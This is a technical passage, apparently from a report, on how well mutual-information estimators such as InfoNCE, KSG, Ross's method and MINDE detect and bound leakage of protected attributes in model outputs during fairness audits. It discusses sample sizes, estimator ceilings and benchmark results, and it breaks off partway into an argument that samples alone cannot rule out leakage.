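InfoNCE has its own ceiling, which depends on the batch size K, not the total number of samples. For each output, the estimator divides the exponentiated score of the true partner by the average exponentiated score of all K candidates. The true partner is one of those candidates, so the average is at least 1/K of the true partner's exponentiated score. The ratio is therefore at most K, and its logarithm is at most log K.

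McAllester and Stratos tested this on Gaussian data with batches of 128, for which the ceiling is 4.85 nats. InfoNCE returned 4.82 nats when the true value was 18.4 and 4.85 when it was 106. *ML-PWS* (2025), a study of information between time series, notes that MINE has no such ceiling. In McAllester and Stratos's test, MINE returned 34.6 nats when the true value was 106, but they describe its training as highly unstable at such values.

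InfoNCE also fell short below the ceiling. In the same Gaussian experiment it returned 2.73 nats when the true value was 4.13.

Both effects can be calculated exactly for a balanced binary attribute that the output fully reveals. A perfect critic gives an exponentiated score of 2 to every candidate from the right group and 0 to every candidate from the wrong one. Let B be the number of the other K − 1 people in the batch who belong to the same group as the person in question. The average exponentiated score is then 2(1 + B)/K, and InfoNCE records log₂(K/(1 + B)) bits for that person. Since each of the others is in the same group with probability one half, the expected estimate is

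E[log₂(K/(1 + B))], where B is binomial(K − 1, 1/2)

With K = 2, the other person is in the same group half the time. The two attributes are then identical, so the critic cannot distinguish which one belongs to the output, and the InfoNCE estimate is 0 bits. Otherwise the estimate is 1 bit, so the average is 0.5 bits.

| Batch size K | Ceiling, log₂ K (bits) | Expected InfoNCE estimate (bits) | True leakage (bits) |
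|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 128 | 7 | 0.99 | 1 |

For all but the smallest batches, the estimate falls short by about 0.72/K bits. An estimate of 0.99 bits, or even 0.5, would still alert an auditor to a complete disclosure. The estimate falls short by a larger fraction for a small minority, because a batch may contain only one or two of its members. If the output fully reveals membership of a 1% minority, the true leakage is 0.081 bits and InfoNCE with K = 128 gives 0.074.

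Large batches also take little computation when the attribute has few values. Song and Ermon note that InfoNCE normally needs K² critic evaluations for a batch of size K, but a binary attribute has only two values to score for each output, so 2K are enough. Poole and colleagues note that an auditor can train the critic on small batches and use a large one only for the final estimate.

### Small leaks are hard to detect for a different reason

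The ceilings become more restrictive as the true mutual information, I, rises. Audits, however, get harder as it falls, because a smaller leak takes more data to distinguish from zero. When the leak is small, the log ratio for one person averages I nats but has a much larger standard deviation, about √(2I) nats. Suppose an auditor has a classifier that gives the true posterior and wants a 95% chance that the 95% lower confidence limit will be above zero. This takes about 3,100 people for a leak of 0.01 bits and about 31,000 for a leak of 0.001 bits.

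*Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) encounters the same problem when measuring how much single positions in a DNA sequence reveal about a gene's expression. The values are typically a few thousandths of a bit, far below InfoNCE's ceiling of log K, but they are difficult to estimate reliably with realistic sample sizes, even when InfoNCE replaces simple histograms.

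Good results at low mutual information in published tests are only weak evidence that an estimator can measure leaks about a binary attribute. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) reports that variational estimators stay accurate with as few as 500 samples if the true value is low. However, its synthetic tests go from 0 to 10 nats in steps of 1 nat, so even the smallest nonzero value is more than a binary attribute can carry.

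Avoiding the ceilings is also not reason enough for an auditor to switch estimators, because the replacement can be too inaccurate for small attributes. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that fits two probabilistic models, one of a variable alone and one of the same variable given the other, and subtracts the second model's log loss from the first's. It returned 104 nats on the Gaussian data, where the true value is 106. On shuffled pairs of news articles, where the true value is zero, it returned −2.4 bits. They count this as close to zero, which is reasonable compared with the 120 bits they found for related articles, but an error of that size is more than twice the most that a model's outputs could reveal about a binary attribute.

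Song and Ermon saw a similar pattern on images. Estimators that model the distributions themselves did poorly when the mutual information was low, and those that train a critic did poorly when it was high. This favours classifiers and critics for small attributes.

### When the attribute has many values

The ceilings can matter when an audit tests whether an output reveals a person's identity, their exact location or a combination of characteristics, because the entropy can then be large enough to reach them. The next table assumes that all values are equally common, that the output fully reveals the value and that the critic is perfect. The last column gives the number of shuffled pairs that NWJ needs for a standard error of 0.1 nats.

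| Number of values | True leakage (bits) | Expected InfoNCE estimate with K = 128 (bits) | Shuffled pairs for NWJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 9,900 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 7.0 | 100 million |

With a million people to tell apart, InfoNCE misses almost 13 of the 19.9 bits needed to identify someone. The ln N ceiling matters here too, because a method that relies on independent samples of true and shuffled pairs needs at least a million of each to guarantee a lower bound of 19.9 bits. McAllester and Stratos's 2 ln N + 5 ceiling is much looser. By 7,400 samples it exceeds the entropy of identity among 8 billion equally likely people, although that doesn't mean any method can reach it.

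An auditor who knows the attribute's distribution can avoid both ceilings, which apply only to methods that must work for every distribution. If the auditor picks people at random from a register of a million, the entropy is known to be 13.8 nats and only the classifier's log loss needs estimating. By a result of McAllester and Stratos, 10,000 held-out records are enough to estimate a log loss capped at 20 nats to within 0.27 nats, with 95% confidence. If the classifier identified nearly everyone, the lower limit on mutual information would be about 13.5 nats. The hard part is training a classifier that can recognise a million people.

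A saturated estimate is more of a problem when information about one attribute masks information about another. Ozair and colleagues describe this in video, where successive frames share information about every object in the scene. A critic can pick the right next frame from a random batch by tracking a few objects, so training does little to make it learn about the rest.

The same can happen in an audit. Suppose an output reveals both a person's sex and which of 1,024 equally populated areas they live in, a total of 11 bits. With a batch size of K = 64, a critic that uses only the area gives an InfoNCE estimate of 5.94 bits. A critic that also uses sex gives 5.97 bits, so one bit of leakage about sex raises the estimate by only 0.03 bits. If the auditor tests sex separately with the same batch size, the estimate is 0.99 bits.

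Testing each attribute separately can miss a leak, because an output can reveal a combination of two attributes while revealing nothing about either one alone. For example, it might show only whether a person's sex and age group match a certain pattern. Testing small combinations of attributes jointly covers this case without reaching the ceilings. Sex combined with eight equally common ethnic groups has sixteen values and at most 4 bits of entropy, and InfoNCE with K = 128 can recover about 3.9 of those bits.

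## How nearest-neighbour estimators behave in high dimensions

An older family of estimators uses the distances between data points, without training a classifier or critic. The best-known is KSG, named after the initials of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, who introduced it in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004).

### From distances to information

KSG compares two continuous variables, such as exact age and a credit score. For each of N people, it takes three steps:

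1. Measure how far every other person is in age and in score, and treat the larger of the two as the joint distance.
2. Find the k-th nearest neighbour by joint distance, where k is a small number such as 3, and call that distance r.
3. Count the people whose age is less than r away, n_x, and the people whose score is less than r away, n_y.

The estimate, in nats, is

I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

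Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and satisfies ψ(1) = −0.577 and ψ(m + 1) = ψ(m) + 1/m. If digammas were exactly logarithms and the counts were large, each person would contribute about log(kN/(n_x n_y)). When age and score are independent, the share of people who are close on both is the product of the shares who are close on each, so this logarithm is near zero. Dependence puts more people in the joint neighbourhood than the product predicts, which makes the contribution positive. Kraskov and colleagues illustrate the counts using a point with k = 1, n_x = 5 and n_y = 3. In a sample of 50, that point would contribute 0.36 nats.

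The digammas come from an exact result about the ball around a point that reaches just to its k-th neighbour. The logarithm of the probability inside this ball averages ψ(k) − ψ(N), whatever the distribution. Converting this probability to a density requires dividing by the ball's volume, which is correct only if the density is constant throughout the ball. KSG uses the same radius for the joint count and both separate counts, so the volumes cancel and some of the errors from uneven density should cancel too.

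### Ross's version for a discrete attribute

Distances between group labels carry no such detail, because two people either belong to the same group or do not. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, adapts the method to this case, which is the one that most attribute audits need. For each person, the auditor finds the k-th nearest output among members of the same group, then counts the people from all groups within that distance. This count, m, includes the k-th neighbour. With N_a for the size of the person's group, the estimate is

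I(A;Y) ≈ ψ(N) + ψ(k) − average of [ψ(N_a) + ψ(m)]

Suppose there are 10,000 people in two equal groups and k = 3. A person whose three nearest neighbours all belong to their own group has m = 3 and contributes 1 bit. With m = 4 the contribution is 0.52 bits, and with m = 10 it is −0.92 bits. Since m is always at least k, the estimate cannot rise noticeably above the entropy of the attribute. Ross also gives a version that weights all groups equally, as Zheng and Li's measure does.

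If the attribute is independent of the output, members of a person's group occupy random places in the ranking of that person's neighbours. The average of ψ(m) over all such rankings is exactly ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(N_a), so the expected estimate is zero in any number of dimensions. Kraskov and colleagues observed the same for KSG in every independent pair they tested, but could only conjecture that it holds generally.

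An expected value of zero also means that estimates are often negative. With 10,000 people and k = 3, the standard error when nothing leaks would be about 0.006 bits if people's contributions were independent. They are not quite independent, because different people can have some of the same nearest neighbours.

### When neighbourhoods stop being local

Nearest-neighbour estimators become unreliable when the output leaks information and has many dimensions. If 10,000 points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller box that holds 3 of them on average has sides of length (3/10,000)^(1/d). That length is about 0.017 in 2 dimensions but 0.92 in 100 dimensions, where the box spans almost the whole range of every coordinate.

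Suppose one coordinate of an audited model's output is below 0.5 for everyone in group 0 and above 0.5 for everyone in group 1, while the other coordinates are random noise. That one coordinate reveals the group completely, and the leakage is 1 bit. The last column gives the approximate value that Ross's estimator would return with k = 3, using the largest coordinate difference as the distance.

| Dimensions of the output | Side of a box holding 3 of 10,000 points | Estimated leakage (bits) |
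|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.1 |

In 2 dimensions, only people very close to the 0.5 boundary have neighbours from the other group. In 100 dimensions, most people's neighbourhoods extend across both halves of the revealing coordinate, so the count m includes nearly as many people from the other group as from their own. The estimate therefore shrinks towards zero, the value for an output with no leakage. For a leak of 0.01 bits through the same coordinate, the estimate would be about 0.0015 bits, well below the sampling noise. A logistic regression would detect either leak far more easily, because it can give little weight to the 99 irrelevant coordinates.

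More data barely help. With a million people instead of 10,000, the estimate for the complete disclosure in 100 dimensions would still be below 0.2 bits. Even in 10 dimensions, it takes 30 billion points to put 3 in a box with a side of 0.1. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) proves that KSG converges to the true value, with a bias that shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/D), ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of samples and D is the combined dimension of the two variables. When D is 10, halving this bound takes about a thousand times as many samples.

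Real output vectors seldom fill the space they lie in. If a vector of 100 numbers varies in only two directions, its neighbourhoods are as small as they would be in 2 dimensions. However, a low latent dimension does not guarantee small neighbourhoods, because it counts only the variables that carry the dependence. In the example, the latent dimension is 1, but the estimator fails because the noise coordinates also contribute to the distance.

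### Strong dependence and a correction for it

Uneven density causes a different error when two continuous variables determine each other almost exactly. If one variable equals the other plus a little noise, the points lie along a thin diagonal strip, and most of the box around any point is empty. KSG treats the density as uniform over the whole box, so it underestimates the density on the strip and therefore the mutual information.

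Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, prove that the number of samples KSG needs for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the true mutual information. This is because each separate count is at least k in the variant of KSG they analyse, which keeps the estimate for a pair of variables from rising much above log N. Their correction uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most, to fit a rotated rectangle around each point's k neighbours. If the rectangle is much smaller than the original box, the algorithm uses the rectangle's volume instead. For a linear relationship in five dimensions, the corrected estimate reached the true value with 100 samples, while KSG had not done so with 100,000.

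The correction assumes that the data are locally close to a straight line or flat surface, and it converged more slowly when the relationship was quadratic. It also needs a threshold for "much smaller", because even uniformly scattered points fit into a somewhat smaller rotated rectangle by chance. Gao and colleagues set the threshold by simulation and warn that too high a value leads to overestimates. *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015) replaces the uniform density with a Gaussian fitted to each neighbourhood.

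This ceiling, like those on variational bounds, matters little for a binary attribute, and Gao and colleagues say it is not particularly troubling for telling dependence from independence. Rotated rectangles would not help in the example with 100 dimensions, because fitting one takes at least as many neighbours as there are dimensions, and raising k from 3 to 100 makes the neighbourhoods even larger.

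### No guarantee in either direction

A nearest-neighbour estimate can be too high or too low on average, whereas a variational lower bound on held-out data is never too high on average. Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars*, explain that a large k usually gives an underestimate because it blurs fine detail, while the bias at small k can have either sign. An estimate of 0.02 bits therefore neither proves a leak of at least that size nor rules out a larger one.

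Error bars measure how much an estimate varies, not how far it is from the true value. Gorle and Weissman (2026), in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*, tested KSG on pairs of nearly identical Gaussian vectors with 8,000 samples and a true value of about 9.6 bits. KSG underestimated this value by an average of 0.41 bits when each vector had one dimension, 1.05 bits with two and 2.40 bits with four. In four dimensions, estimates from separate datasets differed by only about 0.02 bits, so repeating the estimate would not have revealed the error. A binary attribute carries much less information, but the same kind of stable error can occur when the true value is that small.

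The bootstrap, the usual way of getting error bars, inflates nearest-neighbour estimates. It resamples the data with replacement, which creates duplicate points that the estimator treats as very strong local structure. On 200 samples with a true value of 0.32 bits, Holmes and Nemenman obtained a bootstrap average of 1.32 bits. They instead divide the data into non-overlapping subsets, measure how much the estimates vary between subsets, and scale that variation to the full sample size.

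Like Abdelaleem and colleagues, they also check whether the estimate changes with sample size, but in high dimensions this check can miss a large error. For the complete disclosure in 100 dimensions, the estimate is a tenth of the true leakage. It still looks nearly stable, because cutting the sample from 10,000 people to 1,000 lowers it by only about 0.03 bits, close to the sampling noise of about 0.02 bits at the smaller size.

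An auditor can still use nearest neighbours to detect a leak. *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information* (Berrett and Samworth, 2017) compares an estimate on the real data with estimates on shuffled pairs. The test keeps its stated false-alarm rate at any sample size, and the same shuffling works with Ross's estimator. A non-significant result, like a failed attack, sets no upper limit on the leak. When one variable's distribution is known, Berrett and Samworth prove that a version of their test can detect dependence even if it shrinks as the sample grows. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the density's smoothness (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) exceed half the combined dimension. For 100 dimensions, that means more than 50 derivatives, which no auditor could check from a sample.

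### The estimate depends on the distance

Rescaling a coordinate does not change mutual information, but it can greatly change a nearest-neighbour estimate. If the auditor multiplies the revealing coordinate in the 100-dimensional example by 100, neighbours have to be close on that coordinate, and the estimate rises from 0.1 bits to almost 1 bit. Kraskov and colleagues had the same problem with a highly skewed distribution, on which KSG failed until they took logarithms of both variables. Holmes and Nemenman stress that the analyst has to fix the distance measure in advance. Otherwise, a model's owner could try several and report the one with the lowest estimate.

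Text has no natural scale for measuring distance, though numerical measurements may have one. Two job references that differ only in "he" and "she" are almost identical when distance is the number of changed characters, even though that one word may reveal the attribute. An auditor could instead use a language model to convert each text into a vector and measure distances between the vectors. The estimate then applies to the vectors, which, by the data processing inequality, may carry less information about the attribute than the text does.

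Repeated outputs also cause difficulty because identical scores or sentences are at distance zero from each other, so the ranking of neighbours is no longer unique. Kraskov and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise. *A New Mutual Information Estimator for Continuous Censored Variables* describes an extension that lets k vary for points whose k-th neighbour is at distance zero.

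### Where the method works well

For an output of one to three continuous numbers, such as a credit score, Ross's estimator is a good choice. It needs no neural network or training, and its main setting is k, the number of neighbours, for which Kraskov and colleagues suggest 2 to 4. They recommend much larger values for testing only whether two variables are independent, and report good results with fewer than 30 data points. Comparing every pair among 10,000 people takes about 50 million distance calculations, which a computer can do quickly.

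The usual alternative for continuous scores is binning, and the results depend heavily on bin size. With too few people per bin, the estimate approaches the full entropy of the attribute, and with too many it approaches zero. Ross tested both methods on two simulated distributions with 10,000 points each. The best bin size was about 100 points for one and 600 for the other, and an analyst could not have determined this from the group counts. The nearest-neighbour method worked well on both with a small fixed k.

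Foresti and colleagues likewise report that nearest-neighbour estimates take very little computation but fail easily in high dimensions. Abdelaleem and colleagues find that traditional estimators often start to fail at about 10 dimensions, counting both variables together, whereas the output vectors in many audits have several hundred.

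## How the estimators perform when the true value is known

Researchers can measure an estimator's error only by testing it on data built to have a known mutual information. Most such tests use values far larger than a protected attribute can carry, but two recent benchmarks resemble an audit closely enough to be useful.

### Image pairs with a known link

Foresti and colleagues build some of their tests from real images. They draw two class labels whose mutual information they set in advance, then replace each label with a random image of that class. If every image identifies its class unambiguously, the two images have the same mutual information as the two labels. With ten equally common classes, the true value can be anywhere from 0 to 2.3 nats.

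The images come from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The CIFAR-10 tests mostly use embeddings, which are vectors of 16 or 512 numbers that an image-recognition network computes from each photograph. The tests cover two forms of MINE (one with the DV formula, one with NWJ), InfoNCE, KSG, a second nearest-neighbour method called WKL, and two versions of a diffusion-based estimator called MINDE.

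The table gives the errors, in nats, at the two smallest true values. A dash means the run exceeded the time limit or became numerically unstable.

| Estimator | Raw MNIST, true value 0 | Raw MNIST, true value 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 16 numbers, true value 0 | CIFAR-10, 16 numbers, true value 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 512 numbers, true value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE (DV) | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
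| MINE (NWJ) | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| InfoNCE | – | – | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| KSG | – | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| WKL | – | – | 0.00 | 0.50 | – |
| MINDE-C | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.14 | – |
| MINDE-J | – | – | 4.06 | 4.10 | – |

A leak of 0.5 nats would be very large in an audit, since a balanced binary attribute carries only 0.69 nats. The published errors don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, but lower bounds are usually too low. If they were here, the DV form returned about 0.26 nats on raw MNIST and the NWJ form only 0.09. On raw CIFAR-10 photographs, the variational estimators failed completely.

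The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because an estimator that always returns zero has no error on independent data. WKL appears to do this on the 16-number embeddings, where its error equals the true value at every level tested, from 0.00 at 0 to 2.30 at 2.3. The errors are also rounded, so one reported as 0.00 can be as large as 0.005 nats, which is enough for a parity gap of 0.1 when the attribute is binary and balanced.

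An audit is easier than these tests in one respect, because the auditor knows each person's attribute and has to decode only the output, whereas a critic comparing two images has to recognise the class in both. But the classes are the most obvious feature of the test images, and a protected attribute may be much harder to detect in a model's output.

The form of the data can matter as much as the number of dimensions. Foresti and colleagues also pass Gaussian variables through learned, invertible transformations, which leave the mutual information unchanged. At a true value of 1 nat, InfoNCE's error rises from 0.02 on the plain Gaussian data to 0.56 on data bent into an S-shaped surface, and KSG's error rises from 0.01 to 0.26.

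### Diffusion-based estimators

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. To do so, it learns the score, which is the direction in which a small change to a noisy data point would raise its probability fastest. Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi (2023), in *MINDE*, turned this into an estimator. In an audit with a binary attribute, it would work as follows:

1. Add increasing amounts of noise to the outputs until they are close to pure noise.
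2. Train a network to predict the score of a noisy output, sometimes with the person's attribute as an extra input and sometimes without it.
3. Average the squared difference between the two predictions over people and noise levels.

If the output is independent of the attribute, knowing the attribute does not change the true score and the difference is zero. In general,

I(A;Y) ≈ E ∫ (g²/2) ‖s(Yₜ|A) − s(Yₜ)‖² dt

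where Yₜ is the output after noise has been added for time t, s is the score and g sets how fast the noise enters. The formula is exact if the process runs until no trace of the original output remains.

However, the network's predictions contain errors. Let e be the error when the network is given the attribute minus the error when it is not. The squared difference between the predictions then differs from its true value by ‖e‖² plus twice the inner product of e and the true difference. Errors common to both predictions cancel, but the inner product can be positive or negative. Franzese and colleagues therefore state that their estimator is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

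For small leaks, the estimate can be wrong in two ways. If nothing leaks, the true difference is zero and only ‖e‖² remains, so any error makes the estimate too high. If the network learns to ignore the attribute, its two predictions are identical and the estimate is zero, whatever the true leakage. Even with a good network, if the leak is 0.01 nats and ‖e‖² alone contributes 0.001, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.0047 to 0.0173 nats.

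Large overestimates occurred in both benchmarks. MINDE-C, the version described above, returned 0.06 to 0.07 nats for independent image pairs, from which one could wrongly infer a parity gap of up to about 0.35. On one heavy-tailed synthetic distribution, it was off by 1.77 nats when the true value was 0. MINDE-J, which models both variables jointly, was off by about 4 nats on independent embeddings, nearly six times the entropy of a binary attribute.

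MINDE-C overestimates mutual information more when it has fewer samples. For four-dimensional Gaussian vectors with a true value of 8 nats, its average estimate was 360 nats with 100 samples, 29 with 1,000 and 8.1 with 10,000. Abdelaleem and colleagues obtained 131 bits from MINDE-C and 412 from MINDE-J on 16,384 samples of 500-dimensional data with a true value of 4 bits.

Foresti and colleagues show that the number of samples MINDE-C needs grows with the dimension of the variable that receives the noise, so they advise adding noise to the variable with fewer dimensions. In an audit that variable is a group label, so an auditor cannot follow this advice with ordinary Gaussian noise. A later diffusion-type method, *InfoBridge* (2025), compares most favorably with other estimators on high-dimensional data with large mutual information. Audit data are also high-dimensional, but their mutual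 information is not large.

### When few variables carry the dependence

Abdelaleem and colleagues test how the latent dimension affects estimates. They generate pairs of correlated Gaussian variables, then pass each side through a fixed random network that turns it into a vector of 500 numbers. They keep the total information at 4 bits and spread it over 10, 100 or 500 latent pairs.

| Latent dimension | Information per latent pair (bits) | Minimum samples for detection, by their formula | InfoNCE estimate |
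|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 1 to 2 | Close to 4 bits with a few hundred samples |
| 100 | 0.04 | About 550 | Only part of the 4 bits, even with around 100,000 samples |
| 500 | 0.008 | About 18,000 | Far below 4 bits, even with around 100,000 samples |

Below a threshold sample size, the estimates stay near zero however large the critic is. The formula for this threshold comes from random matrix theory, which describes when a real correlation stands out from the chance correlations in a finite sample. The threshold is roughly proportional to the square of the latent dimension and inversely proportional to the total information. Spreading the same information over ten times as many pairs leaves each pair with a tenth as much, and adds chance correlations that can obscure it. The formula assumes a linear Gaussian model and ignores the extra samples needed to learn a nonlinear transformation,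 so it gives a minimum sample size.

The success with 10 latent pairs is encouraging, because KSG returned only 1 to 2.8 bits on the same data. However, each 500-number vector is computed from only 10 variables, with no noise added afterwards, whereas a model's output may vary in hundreds of ways unrelated to the protected attribute.

Abdelaleem and colleagues tested estimation on pairs of images, matching a rotated and rescaled MNIST digit with a different example of the same digit on a noisy background. About 512 pairs were enough to detect the dependence, but accurate estimation took several thousand. With 16,384 pairs, they estimated the mutual information at 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.3.

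The critic's design helps explain why InfoNCE worked here, while Foresti and colleagues could not finish running it on raw MNIST. The critic Foresti and colleagues used processed every possible pair in a batch separately. Abdelaleem and colleagues used a separable critic, which computes one vector per image and scores each pair by the product of its two vectors, so it needs far fewer network evaluations.

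### The detection threshold for a binary attribute

A simple model shows how many people an audit needs when most of the output's variation is unrelated to the attribute. Suppose the output has d coordinates with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, and two groups of equal size differ only in their average outputs, which are a distance s apart.

The output reveals group membership only along the line that joins the two group averages, so the latent dimension is 1. Group membership shifts the output by s/2 in either direction along this line, which adds a variance of s²/4 to the noise variance of 1. For a weak signal, the mutual information is about half the ratio of these variances, or s²/8 nats.

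The auditor does not know the direction of the line and has to estimate it by subtracting one group's sample average from the other's. With N people, half of them in each group, every coordinate of the difference has an error variance of 4/N. Over d coordinates, the squared length of the error is about 4d/N, while the squared length of the true difference is s². The error is smaller than the signal only if

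N > 4d/s²

Since s² is eight times the leakage I, this condition is equivalent to N > d/(2I), with I in nats. For a leak of 0.01 nats (0.0144 bits, about as much as the lender's three scores leak) in an output with 1,000 coordinates, N must therefore exceed about 50,000 people.

*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) gives a formula for the error rate of a linear classifier that estimates the direction in this way. The formula becomes exact as the sample size and the number of dimensions grow in proportion. Errors in the estimated direction have the same effect as dividing the distance between the groups by √(1 + 4d/(Ns²)). At the threshold, the classifier can extract half of the information.

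The next table applies this to the example with 1,000 coordinates, where the best possible attacker is right 55.6% of the time. The last two columns give the expected estimate on new people. Plain logistic regression uses its fitted weights unchanged, while the regularised version shrinks them by the ideal factor.

| People used for training | Attacker accuracy | Plain estimate (bits) | Regularised estimate (bits) |
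|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 52.3% | −0.058 | 0.0024 |
| 50,000 | 54.0% | 0 | 0.0072 |
| 200,000 | 55.0% | 0.0108 | 0.0115 |
| 1,000,000 | 55.5% | 0.0137 | 0.0137 |

The plain estimate equals the true leakage minus d/(2N) nats, which is the error from fitting noise, so it becomes positive at the threshold sample size. An auditor who has fewer people than that and reports negative estimates as zero would report no leakage. Most of the sample is needed to find the direction. If the auditor already knew it, about 2,200 people would give a 95% chance of confirming the leak.

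Larger leaks can also go undetected in this way if the output has enough irrelevant coordinates. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (2008) shows that a classifier that uses every coordinate may do no better than guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable, because the errors in the estimated averages accumulate. It proposes selecting the most important coordinates first, which would help an auditor if the leak were concentrated in a few coordinates.

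Detecting a leak takes fewer people than measuring it. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the sample needed to test whether two Gaussian averages differ grows with √d, whereas the sample needed to learn the direction of the difference grows with d. In the example, their formulas imply that the best possible test needs about 8,000 people for a 95% chance of detecting the leak, with a 5% false-alarm rate. A test that trains a classifier on half of the people and checks whether it beats chance on the other half needs about 20,000.

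These figures assume Gaussian noise with a known covariance and a leak that shifts the average. In the lender's XOR example, both groups have the same average output, so a test of averages would not detect the leak at any sample size.

### Checking an estimate by subsampling

Because an estimate near zero can mean either no leakage or too little data, Abdelaleem and colleagues add checks for whether the sample is large enough. Their procedure is:

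1. Divide the data at random into γ equal subsets that do not overlap, for each γ from 1 to 10, and compute an estimate on every subset.
2. Repeat this with larger critic embeddings until the estimates stop rising.
3. Plot the estimates against γ and fit a curve with a linear and a quadratic term. If the quadratic coefficient is more than a tenth of the linear one, drop the largest γ and fit again.
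4. If the range shrinks to γ = 5 or below, report that the estimate is unreliable.
5. Otherwise, fit a straight line and extend it to γ = 0, which represents an infinitely large sample. Report the value there with a prediction interval.

With 10 latent variables and 256 samples, the fitted line gave an estimate of 4.1 ± 0.2 bits, and the true value was 4. With 16,384 samples, it gave 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, a narrower interval that excluded the true value. The interval measures how well the line fits and does not account for errors that are the same at every sample size.

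Underestimates can pass the reliability checks. On a spiral-shaped test distribution with a true value of 1.02 nats, a critic with 16 units per layer gave 0.69 ± 0.04, and its results were close enough to a straight line to count as reliable. A critic with 256 units per layer gave 0.99 ± 0.05. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied the procedure to an estimator by Letizia and colleagues, 256 samples gave 1.14 ± 0.15 bits, although the true value was 4 bits, and the result still satisfied the rule in step 3. They therefore also advise checking that the data points do not lie systematically below the fitted line.

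An audit below the detection threshold is even harder to diagnose, because the full sample and every subset give estimates near zero, just as they would for a model that leaks nothing. Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge that no general-purpose method can recover information in details too fine for the sample to resolve. They consider modest underestimation a minor concern because the main risk in scientific work is claiming a dependence that does not exist. Underestimation is the more serious error for an auditor who wants to rule out leakage.

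The stopping rule used by Abdelaleem and colleagues also suits large values of mutual information better than small ones. They track the estimate on a held-out batch of 128 examples, find the point in training where it peaks, and report the training estimate from that point. For a leak of 0.01 nats, sampling error on 128 examples is about 0.0125 nats even with a perfect critic, so the peak would be mostly noise. A held-out lower bound does not exceed the true value on average, but reporting the training estimate gives up that guarantee. They justify this choice by assuming that the trained critic is close to optimal.

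In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) train a network on 625,000 synthetic distributions with known mutual information to predict mutual information directly from a whole sample. The network also predicts quantiles, which describe the range in which the estimate should fall. Intervals based on these quantiles were more reliable than bootstrap intervals in their tests, including on distributions not seen in training. An upper quantile resembles the upper limit that a certificate needs, but its accuracy depends on the audited model's outputs behaving like the synthetic distributions.

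### Compressing the output first

Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing high-dimensional data before estimating, even with neural estimators. The CIFAR-10 results support this advice, because estimators that failed on raw photographs became nearly exact on the embeddings. Abdelaleem and colleagues also found that compression reduces the data needed. When they trained a network from scratch on noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, the estimate was still rising at their largest sample sizes, but it settled quickly at about 3 bits when they used a network already trained to classify such photographs.

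In both benchmarks, however, the shared information was the object's class, which image-recognition networks are designed to preserve. Compression that isn't designed to preserve the shared information can discard what a model's outputs reveal about a protected attribute. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested a method called LMI, which compresses each variable and then estimates the mutual information between the compressed versions. When the true value was 4 bits, LMI returned 0.65 bits with 256 samples and 1.6 bits with 16,384.

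Random compression does not lower the detection threshold in the Gaussian example. If the auditor replaces the 1,000 coordinates with 50 random combinations of them, d in the threshold formula falls from 1,000 to 50, but the combinations retain only about a twentieth of the leak, or 0.0005 nats. The required sample is still 50/(2 × 0.0005) = 50,000 people.

Sliced mutual information extends random compression by averaging the mutual information over many one-dimensional projections of the data. *InfoAtlas* (2026) explains that under mild conditions this average is zero only if the variables are independent, so in principle it can detect any dependence. But in the Gaussian example, the average is only a thousandth of the leak, or 0.00001 nats. Using more projections makes the average more precise but no larger. *Curse of Slicing* (2025) finds that the measure also levels off early, even on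 simple low-dimensional data, and then fails to register large increases in dependence.

By the data processing inequality, a valid lower limit computed on the compressed output is also valid for the original, so compression is useful for finding leaks. An upper limit on the compressed output may not hold for the original. If the auditor of the lender's two products keeps only the mortgage decision, the leakage is zero, although anyone who also sees the credit card decision can work out every applicant's group. An upper limit on an embedding of 16 numbers applies to everything an observer receives only if the model's owner releases nothing else.

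## Why samples alone cannot rule out leakage in unrestricted outputs

A better estimator would not supply the missing upper limit. When outputs almost never repeat, a model that leaks nothing and a model that reveals the attribute completely can produce samples with the same distribution. Any calculation that uses only the sample then gives the same results for both models, so an upper limit high enough to be valid for the leaking model is too high to show that the other model leaks nothing.

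### Two worlds that produce the same data

Suppose a model's output has 128 bits, the size of four 32-bit numbers, and all 2^128 possible outputs are equally likely. Consider two worlds that differ in how people's groups relate to these outputs.

In the coin world, a separate fair coin toss decides each person's group, whatever their output. The leakage is zero.

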